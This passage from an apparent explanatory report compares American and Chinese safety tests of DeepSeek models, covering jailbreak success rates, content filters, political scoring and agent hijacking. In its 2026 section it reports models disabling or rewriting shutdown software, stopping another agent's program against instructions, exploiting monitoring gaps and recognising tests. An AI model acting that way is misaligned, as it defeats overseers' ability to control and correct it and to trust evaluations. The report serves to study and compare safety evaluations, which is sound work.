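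Other commentators discussed distillation. Liu Dian of Fudan University's China Institute thought the important change was that Washington had turned a dispute over intellectual property and terms of service into a matter of national security. Zhang Guobin, who runs a Chinese electronics news site, told Sputnik that the United States' real worry is how fast China is catching up.

The nearest thing to a Chinese comment on the testing itself came from the journal *Beijing Cultural Review*, which published a translation of *Red Lines*, the report in which Daniel Remler urged the Commerce Department to assess each major Chinese model within 72 hours. In the preface, reproduced in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the editors called the report a product of "confrontational" thinking, argued that its "security threats" ultimately serve to lobby for the suppression of China, and asked readers to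 read it critically. They did not dispute its test results, and the summary above the translation includes several of them, such as the finding that Chinese models do worse than American ones on cybersecurity evaluations.

The argument that Washington's fear of Chinese competition drove the testing has some support, because the AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and the centre also promotes American ones. That is a good reason to check CAISI's work, but it doesn't show that CAISI was wrong to report that R1-0528 refused 6% of the malicious requests. Fear of competition also doesn't easily explain why CAISI reported that V4-Pro was cheaper than its American rival on most benchmarks, or that no public hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2.

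### Rival rankings

Chinese media usually cite a different ranking to counter the claim that DeepSeek lags. On 6 October 2026, the news site Guancha reported that Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, estimated that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by only 3% on benchmark scores. The gap had been about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Guancha's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) gives DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash a score of 81.1 on LiveBench, a public benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model, a gap of about 3%.

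This doesn't contradict CAISI's finding of an eight-month gap, because CAISI tested V4-Pro, an older model, and converted the gap into time. Two models can score a few points apart on a test that is fairly easy for both and still be months apart on harder work. Guancha also reported Lea's warning that such rankings change. Global Times was less cautious two weeks later, when its commentary celebrated V4.1-Flash's first place among open-source models on Code Arena's web development leaderboard, two days before the ban became public. Neither ranking measures how a model responds to an attack. Someone who read only these reports would know that DeepSeek had nearly caught up, but not that American testers considered its safeguards weak.

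### The merits of openness

Global Times' better argument was that DeepSeek publishes its weights, so users everywhere can test its performance and security, whereas the leading American companies sell "black boxes" that are themselves the largest source of risk. The paper also complained that the Homeland Security notice listed things that "may" happen, with no proof of any. That is a fair criticism of the suspicion of hidden malware, since NIST had listed no test for it. But it does not apply to jailbreaks, which American testers had measured through the same kind of open testing the paper praised, and the commentary did not mention their results.

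In *全量开源！中国AI模型力破西方偏见* (2026), whose title credits Chinese models with breaking "Western bias", the state television channel CCTV4 reported that Hugging Face had turned to Zhipu's open-weight model after closed models refused to help it investigate the attack by OpenAI's models. CCTV4 said the closed models had refused because they could not tell attackers from defenders. This is the strongest evidence Chinese media have used on safety, because it shows that stricter safeguards can also hinder defenders.

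Li Baiyang, who teaches intelligence studies at Nanjing University, told Global Times in March 2025 that a ban on an open-source model would be more symbolic than practical, and asked, "Would the US ban everything built on DeepSeek?" The Homeland Security order partly does so, since it also covers third-party products developed with DeepSeek's models. But it binds only federal civilian agencies, and Li was right that a government can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

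### What a Chinese standards body warned about

Li saw the impossibility of recalling a model as a strength, but a Chinese technical standards body associated with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, saw it as a risk. In September 2025, about two weeks before NIST's release, the body updated its non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework*. It warned that flaws in a model can pass to the applications built on it, and that open-sourcing foundation models "will widen their impact and complicate repairs". It added that open-sourcing would make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. tech360.tv's *DeepSeek Warns of AI Model ‘Jailbreak’ Risks* (2025), a repost of a *South China Morning Post* story, quotes the passage.

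Suppose a hospital, a bank and a school each build a chatbot on the same downloaded model, and someone finds a prompt that makes it reveal private records. If all three used the developer's API, the developer could fix the model once. Because they run their own copies, each has to install a new version, and one of them may have adapted the model so heavily that the new version won't work in its chatbot. The developer may not know that the school uses the model. The House chairmen described a similar problem in their November 2026 report, where they asked for a list of the AI models inside each product.

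The quoted warning is hard to reconcile with the idea that concern about the safety of open Chinese models is merely an American pretext, even though the standards body was not responding to the American tests and the warning covers open models from any country.

The warning also conflicts with another Chinese policy, government support for open-weight models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) found that this support had contributed substantially to the models' success but was not guaranteed to continue. The export controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026 would add a licensing step for some future releases, with a simplified version for open-source models.

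### What the silence is worth

No Chinese body appears to have rerun an American test of DeepSeek to refute it, or challenged a particular number. The detailed objections to CAISI's work came from outside China. Hartford criticized the September 2025 evaluation, and Brand and Lambert criticized the eight-month estimate benchmark by benchmark. There is no sign that Chinese officials quoted either critique.

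DeepSeek would have had trouble denying the main finding. Before CAISI published, the company had already reported in its *Nature* paper that jailbreaks made every model it tested, including its own, much more likely to give harmful answers, and it had advised developers who use open models to add their own risk controls. Huawei and Zhejiang University had also produced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 modified to be safer, which Ticong mentioned in her report on the CAISI evaluation. Building a safer version was a more useful response than a press statement, and it suggests that R1's safeguards were not sound.

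A company's silence about a published finding is only weak evidence that the finding is accurate. Suppose a reader thinks a published attack success rate has a 20% chance of being badly wrong, and that DeepSeek would publicly correct a badly wrong rate 30% of the time and never dispute a correct one. With these invented numbers, DeepSeek's silence lowers the chance of a serious error only to about 15%. Companies have many reasons to ignore a damaging report, including that a reply would bring it more readers. A Chinese laboratory could provide much stronger evidence by attacking the same model weights and publishing its results.

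## Did tests run in China find the same weaknesses?

Tests run in China found mostly the same weaknesses. DeepSeek's researchers found that R1, running without a filter, gave unsafe answers to 86% of questions combined with a jailbreak. Academics in Beijing found similar rates. Chinese and American testers disagree mainly about how much DeepSeek's filters help and what counts as a safe answer to a political question.

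These tests are worth taking seriously even if Washington wanted DeepSeek to look bad, because nobody who ran them had a reason to help Washington. Some of the Chinese testers had commercial interests, but DeepSeek had good reason to play down R1's faults, so its admissions are especially persuasive.

### DeepSeek's test of its own model

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek published their safety tests in a supplement to their *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The paper came out on 17 September 2025, before CAISI's evaluation, so it was not a reply to it.

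The researchers scored R1 both alone and behind the filter that DeepSeek runs on its official services. The filter checks each user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, another DeepSeek model, V3, uses 11 safety rules to judge whether the service should withdraw the reply. The rules cover weapons, hacking and self-harm, but also compliance with local laws and policies. Other companies' models kept whatever filters their makers use. Comparing R1 alone with GPT-4o therefore has the same mismatch as CAISI's comparison, but DeepSeek disclosed it and gave the filtered score as well.

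R1 averaged 95.0% across six public benchmarks with the filter, slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 94.6%, and 85.9% without it. But on HarmBench, the benchmark Cisco used, R1 without the filter behaved safely on only 35% of plain requests with no jailbreak, against 72.7% for GPT-4o and 84.0% for o1. This suggests that R1 often complied without any attack, which Cisco's report had left unclear. R1's score rose to 58% when its visible reasoning was hidden, which fits the finding by Zhou and colleagues that R1's reasoning is less safe than its answers.

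Guo and colleagues blamed the low score on copyright, since R1 tends to supply song lyrics on request, but that can't be the whole explanation. Only 100 of HarmBench's 400 text requests concern copyright. If DeepSeek used all 400, R1 failed 260, so it failed at least 160 of the 300 that don't concern copyright, which is more than half. Even with the reasoning hidden, the same calculation leaves at least 68 failures unrelated to copyright.

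R1 had some refusal training. According to the R1 paper, DeepSeek built a scoring model from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and used its scores to reward R1 for safe replies. But it applied these rewards, along with similar ones for helpfulness, only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because it had found that longer use could teach the model to get high scores without giving better answers. Hartford attributed R1's weak safeguards to a lack of resources, but the paper suggests the cause was at least partly technical.

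### What jailbreaks did to each model

For its jailbreak test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 topics and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. It then combined the questions with jailbreaks drawn at random from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o graded the replies as safe, unsafe or refused. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Unsafe replies to plain questions | Unsafe replies under jailbreak | Refusals under jailbreak |
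|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| V3 alone | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| V3 with DeepSeek's filter | 5.3 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 13.8 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 79.8 |

The 85.9% for R1 alone makes Cisco's 100% easy to believe. DeepSeek apparently tried one jailbreak per question, while Cisco's program could keep trying. If each attempt independently worked 86% of the time, at least one of two attempts would succeed on about 98% of questions.

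Jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe replies by three percentage points for o1 and by 61 for R1. Guo and colleagues concluded that open models are more exposed than closed ones because a local copy has no filter. The table only partly supports this. Qwen2.5, which is also open-weight, gave unsafe replies about as often as GPT-4o. R1 did far worse than V3, although they share the same base model and neither had a filter in this comparison. The most likely cause is the later training that turned the base model into R1.

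The researchers still rated the downloadable R1's safety as moderate, partly because it scored almost the same as GPT-4o on plain questions in 50 languages (74.2% against 75.2%). That rating is fair for someone who asks ordinary questions but too generous for a company whose users might try a jailbreak, because R1 gave unsafe replies to jailbreak attempts nearly three times as often as GPT-4o.

DeepSeek's results with its filter on are harder to accept. DeepSeek reported that the filter cut unsafe replies under jailbreak to 4.3%, but the attacks in *Security Stress Test* worked 98–100% of the time on V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official API. The two tests used different models and attacks, and a skilled tester who chooses attacks will usually succeed more often than one who draws them at random from a collection. DeepSeek may also run the filter in its app but not on its API.

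### Early tests by Chinese researchers

Within three weeks of Cisco's report, researchers at the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom published *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025). They cited Cisco's 100% result without disputing it and tested R1 and V3 in Chinese. Their benchmark, CHiSafetyBench, follows the Chinese government's safety standard for generative AI services. Its categories include discrimination, commercial violations and violations of "values". They compared DeepSeek's models with others from China, most of them older and much smaller.

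R1 scored 71% and V3 84% on multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content, while the best model, one of Alibaba's, scored 91%. The testers also asked risky questions that the benchmark's designers thought a model should decline. R1 declined 68% and V3 60%, the two lowest rates among 14 models, but the testers judged none of R1's replies harmful and only 0.43% of V3's. Zhang and colleagues did not report trying jailbreaks, so their results neither confirm nor contradict Cisco's.

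R1's refusal rate also varied widely by subject. It declined 94% of the questions about values, the highest rate of any model, but only 32% of those about discrimination, compared with 60% for the best model. DeepSeek may have concentrated its refusal training on the subjects that matter most to Chinese regulators.

A larger study, *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), followed in March 2025. The researchers came from Beihang University, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, Singapore's Nanyang Technological University and the AI security laboratory of 360, a Chinese security company that, like Cisco, has products to sell. They wrote 3,100 questions based on the same government standard and asked them in both Chinese and English.

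R1 was much less safe in English than in Chinese. Averaged over the four categories the researchers could score, it gave unsafe replies to 22% of plain questions in Chinese and 62% in English. V3's rates were 9% and 13%. Ying and colleagues reported an average gap of about 22 points between the languages, but nearly all of it came from R1. HarmBench's requests are in English, so Cisco tested R1 in the language where its safeguards were weaker.

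Jailbreaks removed most of that caution. In most categories they worked on R1 80–90% of the time in Chinese and 85–95% in English, close to DeepSeek's own figure for R1. People checked all of the DeepSeek models' replies in this part of the study. V3's rate reached 95–100% in many categories in the Beihang study, but only 36.4% in DeepSeek's test. The two teams used different collections of jailbreaks, and V3 may have been vulnerable to more of the ones Beihang used.

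The same study found large differences among Chinese companies. Under jailbreaks, Tencent's Hunyuan gave unsafe replies only 1.9% of the time, while Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B gave them more than 85% of the time in nine risk categories. Hunyuan's rate is so low that a filter on Tencent's service may partly explain it. Like Cisco, Ying and colleagues suggested that DeepSeek had neglected safety in its low-cost training, but they didn't test this explanation either.

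### A safer version of R1

Huawei and Zhejiang University released DeepSeek-R1-Safe in September 2025, after retraining R1 on 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei reported that the new model resisted nearly 100% of ordinary harmful requests, but only about 40% when users disguised them with jailbreaks such as role-playing. Its overall score across several kinds of test was 83%, which Huawei said was 8–15% better than the original R1 and one of Alibaba's models. The company also said that retraining had reduced R1's performance by less than 1%.

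These are the developers' own figures, and Huawei had an interest in showing what its chips could do. Even so, they suggest that retraining could fairly easily fix R1's weakness on plain requests, but not its weakness to jailbreaks. Huawei also counted politically sensitive requests as harmful, so a foreign company that installed R1-Safe for better safeguards would probably have got more censorship too.

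### What the state's testers publish

China also has an official testing programme, but it publishes little about individual models. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, rated 15 coding models, including two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an article in political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI, reports that CAICT placed two models at high risk, nine at medium, three at low and one in its safest category. CAICT withheld most of the names, so readers can't tell how it rated DeepSeek's models.

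Ding also described a joint test of R1 by CAICT and Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, in which 6% of R1's reasoning touched on sensitive subjects. Peking University researchers found that certain harmless inputs could make R1 reason without stopping, which an attacker could use to waste a host's computing power. None of the best-known American tests of DeepSeek reported this flaw.

### The tests of 2026

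By late 2026, Chinese testers had moved on to newer models and were checking whether an AI agent will let people stop it, which the American tests of DeepSeek had not covered. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety organisation with staff from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1-Flash in October. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the group used DeepSeek's public API and received no money, free computing or special access from the company.

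The model did better than earlier V4 systems on several tests, including one about blackmail. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. That fell to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. In a separate long task, however, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory despite being told not to interfere with it. Fangcun also found that the model could exploit gaps in monitoring.

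DeepSeek commissioned the other major test. In November, the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI published an assessment of the August version of V4-Pro (0813). According to Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed and ran the tests, the two sides agreed in advance that the fee would not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings. However, DeepSeek chose Concordia and can decide whether to hire it again. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, noted that Tencent had also brought in outside firms, including Fangcun, to test a model before release.

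Concordia compared the August version of V4-Pro with the April one and with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found V4-Pro's dangerous abilities weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas it tested: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Concordia also found the August version substantially safer than the April one.

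The safeguards were still weak under attack. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's replies lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails recovered 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the subject. If the two ranges use the same scale, the subject where guardrails helped least was still more than 20 points below its score without an attack. Concordia AI warned that the risk was greatest for people who run the open weights without outside protection. These findings, published in a document that DeepSeek paid for, are close to what American testers had been reporting since January 2025.

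V4-Pro also rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. The similarity between the 40% and Fangcun's 39% is probably a coincidence, because the models and tests were different. Both groups warned that the models often recognised that they were being tested. That could make the models look safer than they are, or less safe if they treat the test as a puzzle and the shutdown script as an obstacle. Neither group's results are a good prediction of what would happen in a real company.

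On 3 December, about a week after Concordia's assessment, DeepSeek announced that it would set criteria for restricting public access to its flagship models (The News International, *DeepSeek sets limits on open-source models as global AI safety fears intensify*, 2026). Withholding weights would limit misuse but make tests like these harder to check.

### Comparing the two countries' findings

| Question | American tests | Chinese tests | Do they agree? |
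|---|---|---|---|
| How often do jailbreaks work on R1? | 100% (Cisco); 94% for R1-0528 (CAISI) | 85.9% without a filter (Guo and colleagues); mostly 80–95% (Ying and colleagues) | Yes |
| Do closed American models resist better? | Yes, though Cisco's rates ranged from 26% to 86% | Yes, with rates of 12–30% (Guo and colleagues) | Yes |
| Do some other Chinese models resist better? | GLM-5.2 appears to (CAISI) | Hunyuan does (Ying and colleagues) | Yes |
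| Does DeepSeek's filter stop jailbreaks? | Attacks on V4-Pro through the API worked 98–100% of the time (*Security Stress Test*) | It cut R1's unsafe replies to 4.3% (Guo and colleagues) | No |
| Is it a fault to repeat Beijing's political line? | Yes (CAISI) | No, and contradicting it can be a fault (Zhang and colleagues) | No |
| How easily can attackers hijack an agent? | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely to obey as American frontier models (CAISI) | No comparable rate | Only the American side measured it |
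| Do agents resist being shut down? | Not among CAISI's published findings on DeepSeek | 39% for V4.1-Flash (Fangcun); 40% for V4-Pro without guardrails (Concordia AI) | Only the Chinese side measured it |

Chinese and American testers score the same political behaviour in opposite ways. One China Unicom question concerned Ren'ai Reef in the South China Sea, which both China and the Philippines claim. China Unicom's testers marked V3's answer as wrong and accepted R1's, which avoided choosing an option. They presumably wanted the answer that supports China's claim, which CAISI might well have counted as a Communist Party talking point. A model can't do well on both tests, and neither is a reliable guide for a reader who wants a politically neutral model.

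The political results do agree on one point, that DeepSeek's models seem to stay closer to official Chinese standards when the user writes in Chinese. In the Beihang study, R1 violated "core socialist values" in 15% of its replies in Chinese and 60% of those in English. CAISI found V3.1 closer to the party's positions in Chinese than in English. The comparison is loose, because the "core socialist values" category also includes promoting terrorism and ethnic hatred, which any government would call unsafe.

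CAISI's hijacking result has been checked much less. Fangcun found that V4.1-Flash could follow deceptive instructions during long tasks, which sounds like a related weakness, but the published account gives no rate and the model is more than a year newer than R1-0528. No Chinese laboratory appears to have published a hijacking rate for R1-0528, although a laboratory could measure it with the public framework AgentDojo.
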